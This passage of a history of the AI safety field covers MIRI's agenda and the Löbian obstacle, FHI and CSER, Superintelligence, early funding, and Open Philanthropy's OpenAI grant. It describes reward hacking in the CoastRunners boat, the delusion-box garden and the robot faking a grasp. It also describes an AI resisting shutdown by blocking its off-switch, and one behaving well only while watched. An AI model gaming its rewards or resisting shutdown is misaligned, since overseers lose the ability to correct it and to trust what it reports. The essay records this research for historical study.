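Muehlhauser moved from strategy to technical work because he thought nobody else was going to make technical progress, and because he expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to design a system. Technical work also got more attention from academics and attracted more intelligent people. He wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" thinking about strategy as well, so for him mathematics was partly a way to recruit people for that work. He had started a reading group on Bostrom's draft and was inviting people from the mathematics workshops.

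Yudkowsky's reasons for turning to mathematics were nearly all about the problem itself. He expected a powerful AI to rewrite its own code, and any rewrite might permanently distort its goals. He thought testing couldn't rule this out, because a superintelligent AI would have options that no tested version had. In his example, an AI that wants people to smile passes every test while making them happy is its only way to get smiles. Once it can manufacture smiling faces, it fills the world with those instead. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI's beliefs about the world would be probabilistic, but he wanted the part that approved changes to its own code to be as dependable as a proof.

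Steinhardt and Amodei found the example implausible. They argued that an AI too brittle to cope with changed circumstances would fail long before it became dangerous, because circumstances change all the time. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understands the world perfectly well, but the programmers have misunderstood the AI. A working mind can notice and correct a false belief because it leads to failed predictions, whereas a bad goal causes no such failure. This is a good answer to their objection, but it doesn't show that formal logic is the right remedy.

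Steinhardt doubted that logical methods would scale to human-level AI, and one exchange suggests that Yudkowsky had misjudged where the field was going. Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around but had lost. "No, neural networks are the hottest thing around," Steinhardt replied. Yudkowsky answered that the newer kind relied less on mystery and that researchers now preferred methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals. Neural networks went on to dominate AI, and researchers still understand their internals poorly. But Yudkowsky also described what happened fairly well when he said that developers first look for whatever works, then try to interpret it, and use it anyway if they can't.

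The two sides also disagreed about who would use MIRI's results. Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard for any small team and had to become an academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic if he could picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI even though nobody had known how to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier. He had never had much hope of handing MIRI's results to an unrelated AGI project at the last moment, and he thought an AI would be safe only if its builders had designed it for safety from the beginning. Muehlhauser agreed that such a design would differ greatly from the easiest route to AGI, which he expected to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms".

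### Building an AI "as necessary"

Yudkowsky summed up the mission at that meeting as "just go do it". He said the work didn't have to be done at MIRI, but it did require a project far more concerned about safety than any that existed. Muehlhauser was less sure that MIRI should build anything, and when they updated the bylaws in early 2013, they had to find wording both could accept.

Under the new bylaws, MIRI existed to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". It would do research, raise awareness and give advice, and a final provision allowed it to "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". In a footnote to a post for MIRI that year, Muehlhauser called this provision a compromise. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or an organization much like it, creating the Friendly AI. Muehlhauser hoped that this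 would never be necessary, and noted that few people thought a nonprofit had much chance of building the first AI. But he worried that powerful people would ignore the problem until it was too late to develop the mathematics, so he wouldn't rule out MIRI building the AI itself.

The compromise settled little in practice, because both men wanted the same research done next. It left open the last step of the theory of change, which was who would build the AI. If MIRI built it, MIRI could keep its results secret and apply them itself. If someone else did, MIRI would have to persuade them to adopt a design that was probably slower and more expensive.

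In the same post, Muehlhauser gave a short argument for Friendly AI research that the philosopher Nick Beckstead had suggested to him. One premise was that such research is the most promising way to make the arrival of machine intelligence go better. Muehlhauser considered this premise the most dubious and least explored part of the argument, though MIRI had based its program on it only months earlier.

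### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's best-known early problem concerned an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it tries to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 prevents the AI from trusting its successor, even though both reason in exactly the same way.

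The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Let T be a consistent formal system strong enough to do arithmetic. Such a system can also express statements about what it can prove. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

This is surprising because "if T proves P, then P is true" looks like a modest claim that T's proofs are reliable. By the theorem, T can prove this claim only for statements P that it can already prove.

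To see why, suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Adding "P is false" to T as an axiom gives a larger system that can prove that T doesn't prove P. Since adding that axiom causes a contradiction exactly when T proves P, the larger system has proved its own consistency. Kurt Gödel had shown that a system of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent. The larger system is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

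In the AI's case, P is the statement that a given action is safe. The AI can't check all of its successor's actions in advance, because the more capable successor is meant to handle situations the AI can't foresee. The AI therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe in T is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this guarantee for an action only if T also proves that the action is safe. If T proved the guarantee for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

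An obvious repair is to give the AI a stronger system: T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. The AI can then trust a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the stronger system. Each machine therefore has to be logically weaker than the one that built it, and a long series of improvements would run out of logical strength.

The four people at MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012, found another possible way around the obstacle. They produced a probabilistic logic that MIRI described as a "loophole" in a related theorem by Alfred Tarski, who had shown that a system of this kind can't define truth for its own statements. Paul Christiano, who developed the idea further, suspected that the impossibility came from demanding infinite precision. A system that assigns probabilities to its own statements might be able to describe those probabilities almost exactly, which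 might be good enough.

Yudkowsky valued the Löbian obstacle because it was "crisp" enough for other people to work on, and because it gave them a way into the larger subject of how a mind can reason reliably about itself. He found hardly any other part of Friendly AI that he could hand to outsiders in this way. The transcript shows that Steinhardt had assumed MIRI chose the problem because a safe AI would have to solve it. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that it was not a big obstacle to AI and might never come up in the theory that finally worked. MIRI's scientific reasons are hard to separate from its interest in credibility, because a precise problem attracts mathematicians and may also teach them something. But the problems that are easiest to state precisely may not be the most important.

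### From "Friendly" to "aligned"

MIRI's work changed, but not all at once. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2013) reported on an April party to celebrate its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute, held during a workshop with 11 visiting researchers. Yet Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March on strategic research, and Carl Shulman, another staff researcher, was due to spend nearly the whole year on it. MIRI preferred workshops to hiring because a small workshop cost only about $5,000 and let it test which people and formats produced results. Its publications also shifted toward mathematics, with papers in 2013 on probabilistic logic, programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, and the Löbian obstacle.

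In December 2014 two MIRI researchers, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, gathered the open problems into a technical agenda called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI later named this work agent foundations. The largest part concerned how an ideal reasoner would work. Such a reasoner would need a model of a world that contains the reasoner itself, a sound way to make decisions, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved, and grounds for trusting a more capable successor, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises. Yudkowsky had explained the approach at the 2013 meeting by comparing it to automated proof. He thought nobody should try to build a practical theorem-prover without knowing how an ideal one would work with unlimited computing power.

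The rest of the agenda dealt with how an AI could learn what people value and how to build one that accepts correction. Both topics had come up at that meeting. Steinhardt had wanted MIRI to study how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn a goal it doesn't start with, and said this excited him much more than the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky had proposed the off-switch problem. An AI that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't stack blocks once it is off. Steinhardt suggested running the AI inside a program that halts on a signal. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could put a hand in front of the button or build a new machine without one, and he wanted an AI that had no reason to do either.

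The agenda's main term for a safe system was "aligned", where MIRI would once have written "Friendly". Soares and Fallenstein used it for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is very close to what "Friendly" had meant. The most likely reason for the change of wording is credibility. In MIRI's notes on a conversation in January 2014, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that MIRI's cultural distance from other researchers might be a bigger problem than the difficulty of its arguments. Steinhardt would have introduced the subject through software errors in the autonomous systems that people increasingly rely on. Muehlhauser said he had once drafted a similar introduction titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people weren't excited by it. "Aligned" was similarly sober and easier for others to adopt.

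Soares became executive director in 2015 and kept the same direction while coordinating more with other researchers, according to Timelines Wiki. Muehlhauser left for a research job at GiveWell. Three years earlier, GiveWell's co-founder had advised donors against giving to MIRI, and he later changed his mind about how much of their money AI risk deserved.

The agenda had one major success in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Soares counted it as serious progress on at least two of the agenda's big open problems. The same year, another MIRI researcher, Jessica Taylor, began leading a second research program, on aligning machine learning systems, and MIRI divided its research time between the two. Soares attributed this to new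 researchers bringing their own views of the problem and said it wasn't a change of strategy.

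## 2005–2017: Universities and machine learning researchers take up the problem

Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, when the Singularity Institute still stated on its tax returns that its purpose was to create a Friendly AI. FHI aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". It intended to study several technologies, including AI, and had no plans to build anything.

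FHI reworded this goal every few years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's first researchers, lists the versions. In 2008 the institute would "bring excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity", and in 2017 it would explore how "to ensure a long flourishing future". None of the versions mentions AI, although much of the institute's research shifted to AI during those years.

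At first FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was paying for research on it. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in money. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired the technical researchers Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey in 2011 and 2012.

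The likeliest explanation for this turn is Sandberg's, that Bostrom found the subject much deeper than he had expected. Ough (2024), in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, connects it with the revival of AI research in the early 2010s. But Bostrom was already circulating a draft in January 2011, before the breakthrough in neural networks, which Burden (2023) dates to 2012 in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. A £1.2 million grant for research on future technology also came after Bostrom had started writing.

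### AI as one danger among several

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price introduced him to the cosmologist Martin Rees, who worried more about biotechnology, and in 2012 the three proposed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The University of Cambridge announced that the centre would address "extinction-level" risks from biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI.

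In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) defined existential risks as, roughly, catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault" because they arise from human technology. Price left out asteroids and volcanic eruptions, which Bostrom's definition covers, because scientists had studied them better and they were probably smaller dangers.

The founders openly wanted respectability. Price conceded that some of these ideas sounded like science fiction, but thought that if the risks were real, serious scholars added to the danger by avoiding them. He hoped that Cambridge would give the ideas the "academic respectability that they deserve". Listing AI beside other dangers helped because people could join without accepting the case about AI. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that engineered bacteria worried him most and that AI seemed far-fetched by comparison. Price himself had not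 seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run both institutes, credited FHI with creating "legitimacy" for the idea of reducing existential risk, in notes that Open Philanthropy (2014) published.

An institute that covers several dangers tends to study questions that apply to all of them, such as how likely each one is, how bad it would be, and who should act. FHI surveyed experts about when human-level AI might arrive and found little agreement. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race in which AI teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. If the winner takes everything, each team has a reason to take fewer precautions, and learning how close its rivals are can strengthen that incentive.

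CSER's research was similar. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016), in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, reported that the centre had grown in a year from one researcher to eight, who worked on decision theory, new ways to forecast technological risks, biosecurity, law, and the ethics of policies that affect future generations. Technical research on AI safety was still only planned for the following year. He wrote that CSER's early grants leaned toward philosophy and social science partly because of its leaders and their reputations. None of the three founders was a machine learning researcher.

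### Why Oxford closed the institute

FHI's funding grew quickly once AI drew public attention. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and FHI's staff reached about 40. But in 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and much of the second grant went unspent. FHI's largest team left the following year to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed the institute on April 16, 2024.

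In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg recalls that staff jokingly measured paperwork in "Oxfords". One Oxford was the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

Oxford gave much less detail. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of capacity to manage it.

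In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, the university denied that the email had anything to do with the closure. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the conflict had other causes.

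FHI was partly at fault. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its program for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and told Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into those relations.

Oxford probably wasn't rejecting the subject, since the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in a more conventional academic style, outlived FHI in the same faculty. The university had made the subject respectable, but it expected FHI to behave like a philosophy department, even though FHI employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

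### From Bostrom's book to Puerto Rico

Bostrom's chapter grew into a book, *Superintelligence*, which was published in 2014 and became a bestseller. Its argument rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which is close to what Yudkowsky had concluded in 2002. The instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, is that AIs with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly any goal.

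Bostrom imagined an AI that makes paperclips to show how hard it is to specify a safe goal. If told to make as many as possible, it would turn the Earth into a paperclip factory. Asking for only one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. It would keep recounting and turn the planet into counting equipment.

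Little of this was new to readers of LessWrong, but Bostrom was an Oxford professor, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised his book. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI the following year, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. Burden points out that Bostrom's argument treats a superintelligence as a consistent maximizer of some quantity, which humans are not. AI developers could also reasonably ask how the argument applied to any existing program.

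The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded in 2014, brought such people together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on January 2–5, 2015. FLI organized the meeting with CSER, and Tallinn paid for it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from CRASSH, the Cambridge research center that hosted CSER. The organizers kept the media out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission.

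After the meeting, AI researchers from universities and companies signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter didn't mention extinction. An accompanying list of research priorities divided the work on robustness into four parts: verification (whether engineers built the system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security (protection against deliberate tampering), and control (whether people can still correct the system once it is running). Control included the off-switch problem that Yudkowsky had raised in 2013. An engineer could work on any of the four without having an opinion about superintelligence, which the document discussed separately as a long-term concern.

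Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research, according to its *January 2015 Newsletter*, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. That July, Tegmark announced in *And the winners are…* (2015) that 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals, would receive about $7 million. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) described some of the projects. One team wanted to teach AI to infer people's preferences from their body language, another wanted to build a system that could explain its decisions, and a third was looking for ways to keep weapons under human control.

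The program funded policy work as well as engineering. Its largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge center on AI strategy and policy. Other grants were much smaller. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported receiving $49,310 for a forecasting project. Together with $8,700 from FHI, the grant would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

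In an interview in Malay Mail (2015), Tegmark said that all earlier investment had gone into making AI more intelligent, and that this was the first investment in managing it wisely. He overlooked what MIRI and FHI had been spending for years, but this was the first large sum that any AI researcher could apply for.

### Reward hacking, from thought experiment to boat race

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, had six authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Three of them knew MIRI's ideas well. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Paul Christiano had helped develop MIRI's probabilistic logic. The six wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended harm from poor design. Of their five problems, reward hacking shows most clearly how they turned a worry about superintelligence into something people could study in a laboratory.

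Many AI programs learn by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Designers choose the reward to stand for something they want, such as a clean room. A program hacks its reward when it earns a high reward without achieving what the designers wanted. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision. Yudkowsky's AI that fills the world with artificial smiles also hacks its reward, but with much more power.

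Researchers couldn't experiment on a superintelligence, but they could look for the same behavior in simple programs. They needed a program that learned, a reward, and a separate measure of what they wanted. If the reward rose but the other measure didn't, the program was hacking its reward. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving simulated worlds "delusion boxes" that would let a program distort its view of its surroundings to make them look better than they were.

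In December 2016, Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described a program trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

In 2017 a team at the AI company DeepMind built a simple simulated garden in which a program was supposed to water tomatoes. The garden contained a delusion box, a square that made all the tomatoes look watered whenever the program stood on it. Standard learning programs learned to stand on the square.

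Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried a remedy that year. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better, and a program learned from the answers what to aim for, which replaced a reward written by hand. About 900 answers were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. But one simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

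Engineers usually make progress this way, by finding a failure, fixing it and looking for the next one. Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 that such testing wouldn't be enough for a much more capable AI. The boat race can't settle that dispute, because the program circling in the lagoon was unaware of being watched, and a more capable one might behave well only while it was being watched. But the experiments showed that reward hacking happens in real programs, and they gave researchers a way to compare remedies.

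### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Its mission was to reorient AI research toward "provably beneficial" systems. Russell thought the field was wrong to define success as how well a machine achieved the objective it was given, because any mistake in that objective would do more damage as the machine improved. He wanted machines to start out unsure of what people want and learn it by watching them.

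Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two Berkeley colleagues formalized this idea in 2016 as a game played by a person and a robot. The robot succeeds only if the person gets what they want, but it has to infer what that is from the person's behavior. This suggests an answer to the off-switch problem. A robot that is certain it should stack red blocks has a reason to protect its switch, but a robot that is unsure can treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it is doing something wrong, which gives it a reason to let the person switch it off. That reason weakens if the robot becomes more certain of its goal or comes to believe that the person often makes mistakes.

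That year, Armstrong, at FHI, and Laurent Orseau, at DeepMind, took another approach to the problem, studying how to interrupt a learning program repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions. By then, philosophers and researchers at AI companies were writing papers together, though they had started from quite different questions.

### How the field came to be called "AI safety"

FLI's announcements show the phrase "AI safety" catching on during 2015. The January meeting was titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", and in July Tegmark wrote of helping to "keep AI beneficial". In an August newsletter, the Future of Life Institute (2015) called the same grant winners "AI safety research teams". By October, FLI's website had given the January meeting a new heading, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). The phrase was older, and the Singularity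 Institute had already replaced "Friendly" with "safe" in its 2010 mission.

Russell was using another term, "value alignment", by November 2014, a month before MIRI published its agenda on "aligning" superintelligence. One of the 2015 grants funded a project of his with "value alignment" in its title. In January 2017, participants in FLI's next large conference, at Asilomar in California, drew up 23 principles for AI, one of which was titled "Value Alignment".

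*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* says that some people adopted "alignment" specifically for the problem of stopping a superintelligence from going rogue. Its author's 2021 thesis says that the term had become more popular than "AI safety" and referred more specifically to existential risk. For a few years, then, "alignment" had a narrower meaning than "safety", until its meaning also broadened with GPT-3 and its successors.

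Statements from the time support the author's view that people chose "AI safety" partly for legitimacy. In the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants announcement, Tegmark said the danger with the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents without extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Sandberg recalls that FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences because AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, though the researchers were also genuinely interested.

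Some participants had other reasons for avoiding dramatic language. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that a film needs a protagonist and a good story, so anyone who plans around film plots will neglect more likely outcomes. CSER is also an exception to the general pattern, because its founders put "existential risk" in its name and relied on Cambridge and on Rees's reputation to make it respectable.

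The pursuit of credibility explains the field's new vocabulary better than its new research. Machine learning had produced programs capable enough to fail in ways worth studying, such as the one in the boat race. Burden credits machine learning with giving researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like.

### Did the new framing dilute the concern about extinction?

People who feared extinction had reason to regret the broader term "AI safety". *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* recalls that Yarin Gal, a research director at Britain's AI safety institute, accepted that label for his work but not "AI existential safety". It also argues that dividing the field into "short-term" and "long-term" safety did some harm, because the division assumed that any threat to human existence was far away. A donor who funded long-term safety in 2015 could easily have concluded that the work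 was not urgent.

Defenders of the new framing usually say it brought in people who could do the work, and the number of such people certainly grew. The post *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI* describes a center with ten years of funding and at least ten or so new research posts at Cambridge, Oxford, Berkeley, Imperial College London and elsewhere. The center was meant to make the subject one where talented people could expect "lasting careers". In 2005, few people would have built a career on Friendly AI, when the Singularity Institute was almost the only employer.

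Numbers are weak evidence of motives, since researchers who need money will describe their work in whatever terms a funder uses. Individual careers are better evidence. Jan Leike worked at FHI, helped develop the method of learning from human comparisons, and later led alignment research at OpenAI. Ough notes that the method now underlies every major language model. Leike's career supports both sides of the argument, because the framing recruited someone who could solve a hard technical problem, and companies then used the solution to build chatbots they could sell.

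Organizations that used the milder language could still take strong positions later. FLI, whose president had dismissed the Terminator scenario as a distraction, campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

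## 2010–2026: Funders change what they pay for

Holden Karnofsky took AI risk seriously by 2010, when he wrote in a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit*, that AI carried enormous risks as well as benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good use of donors' money, and in 2012 he advised them not to support it. By 2016 he was devoting more of his senior staff's time to AI risk than to any other cause.

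In the comments, a reader suggested that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would do more good than the best charity for people alive today. Karnofsky replied that he had discussed many such projects and wasn't convinced that any of them would help. He felt that giving to them would be like falling for "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward later. You can't be certain the stranger is lying, so by a simple calculation of expected value, you should hand it over.

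The philosopher Nick Beckstead answered with the example of voting. In some swing states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't dismiss voting as a Pascal's mugging. An effort with the same chance of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would reduce the risk by one in a billion on average. With about 7 billion people alive, that would save an average of seven lives. Karnofsky said he would happily pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the estimate, but he had no estimate he trusted for the projects he had seen.

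Karnofsky was no more hopeful in May 2011, when he and Dario Amodei questioned Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who later co-founded the Cambridge center on existential risk. In the edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagree about whether anyone could do useful work so early. Karnofsky compared such work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at 10 percent or more and felt like someone trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or that the obvious ways of defusing it might set it off. Tallinn later became one of the field's largest donors, Karnofsky directed an even larger fund, and Amodei co-founded an AI company.

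### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky had doubts because he assumed that any topic this important would have experts, and that if almost none of them endorsed the institute's arguments, they must have good reasons. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that his own distinction between tools and agents had seemed likely to be one of those reasons.

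In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's ideas, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no particular argument against them. Before Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Karnofsky skimmed it and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because he thought it made much the same case that MIRI had been making without success. Instead, public figures praised it, Stuart Russell agreed with its central worry, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico meeting in January 2015 convinced him that no established field had members who could count as experts on the question.

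Most of this evidence concerned what other people thought of the argument. Bostrom and the organizers of the Puerto Rico meeting had worked to make the subject respectable, and their success is a large part of why a major funder took it up. But deep learning also made it look harder than Karnofsky had assumed to build AI whose reasoning people could inspect, and easier to build agents.

Karnofsky's standards for charities changed too. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he says he used to distrust any plan that didn't allow for trial and error. Reading about the history of philanthropy persuaded him that donors had sometimes succeeded through foresight alone. GiveWell's original approach would probably have excluded AI risk whatever he thought of Bostrom's book, because nobody can test in a trial whether a program prevents extinction.

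### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

By 2016 Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, which had begun as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It judged causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are already doing), and tractability (how much extra money could achieve).

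The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours writes the same three criteria as a formula:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three terms stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the intermediate quantities cancel. An extra $1 million doubles the resources of a field that has $1 million, but adds only 1 percent to a field that has $100 million. A funder who follows the formula will therefore tend to leave a cause as it becomes popular. In 2015, Karnofsky worried that the attention that had convinced him might have convinced everyone else too.

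Karnofsky made the case for the new priority in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2016. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. It could do catastrophic harm if someone misused it or it pursued badly specified goals. He thought the overall likelihood of a catastrophic accident was not high, but that the stakes were high enough to justify the priority. Existing groups were small and had little contact with mainstream AI researchers, and Elon Musk had shifted his focus to OpenAI.

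Tractability had been his biggest reservation. He had believed that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that earlier technical work would be useless. A 20-year timeline weakened that objection, and his advisors could now name problems to work on, such as stopping an AI from tampering with its own reward. He also thought that even if the first projects came to nothing, funding them would leave more trained people thinking about the problem. This standard argument for field-building is hard to disprove because nearly any grant trains someone.

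Karnofsky worried that he was in an echo chamber, because his closest technical advisors and the effective altruism community all encouraged him. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. To test his views, he asked to talk with 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25. They were less hostile than he had expected, though most had not thought much about the subject. Some prominent researchers who were likely to be skeptical declined to talk.

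He also thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive at that point. He was interested in funding policy analysts even if all they did was argue against regulation for the foreseeable future. Within seven years his foundation was rapidly increasing its grants for AI policy.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy began by funding academics. By October 2016 it had given about $7.5 million for work on AI risk, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and most of that was for Russell's new center at Berkeley. In March 2017 it announced a $30 million grant, four times that total, to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join its board.

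When OpenAI asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the reasoning in unusual detail. If transformative AI came sooner than expected, it would probably come from one of a few companies and labs, of which OpenAI and DeepMind looked like the leaders. Such a lab would then matter far more than any group working only on safety. The grant would put Karnofsky on the board, where he and another director would oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. This was meant to make OpenAI safer and, through its example, make safety a respectable career elsewhere.

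The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and considered the research it funded a bonus. It also disclosed that its technical advisors Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI, which it was about to fund, and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made communication easy.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI had wealthy backers and little need of the money, so it must have wanted something else. He thought it wanted an endorsement that would signal to people worried about AI risk that OpenAI was on their side. The foundation had listed greater legitimacy for safety work among the grant's benefits, but it hadn't considered that the grant might also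 make OpenAI seem more legitimate. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017), one-eighth of the OpenAI grant.

The forecast behind the grant was very good. Few people in 2017 would have predicted that OpenAI would start the worldwide race to build language models. Karnofsky also got the position he wanted, as one of the four directors OpenAI listed when Musk left in early 2018.

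What Karnofsky achieved on the board is much less clear. Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant says that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them. The same defender points out that anyone's influence on a board is hard to establish, which was already true in 2017, when the foundation made influence the main reason for the grant.

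Amodei and Christiano had left OpenAI by early 2021, and Karnofsky left the board that year, after Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director in 2021. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. Open Philanthropy had planned to rely on persuasion among people who shared its values, and had no plan for a conflict in which the employees and the main investor backed the chief executive.

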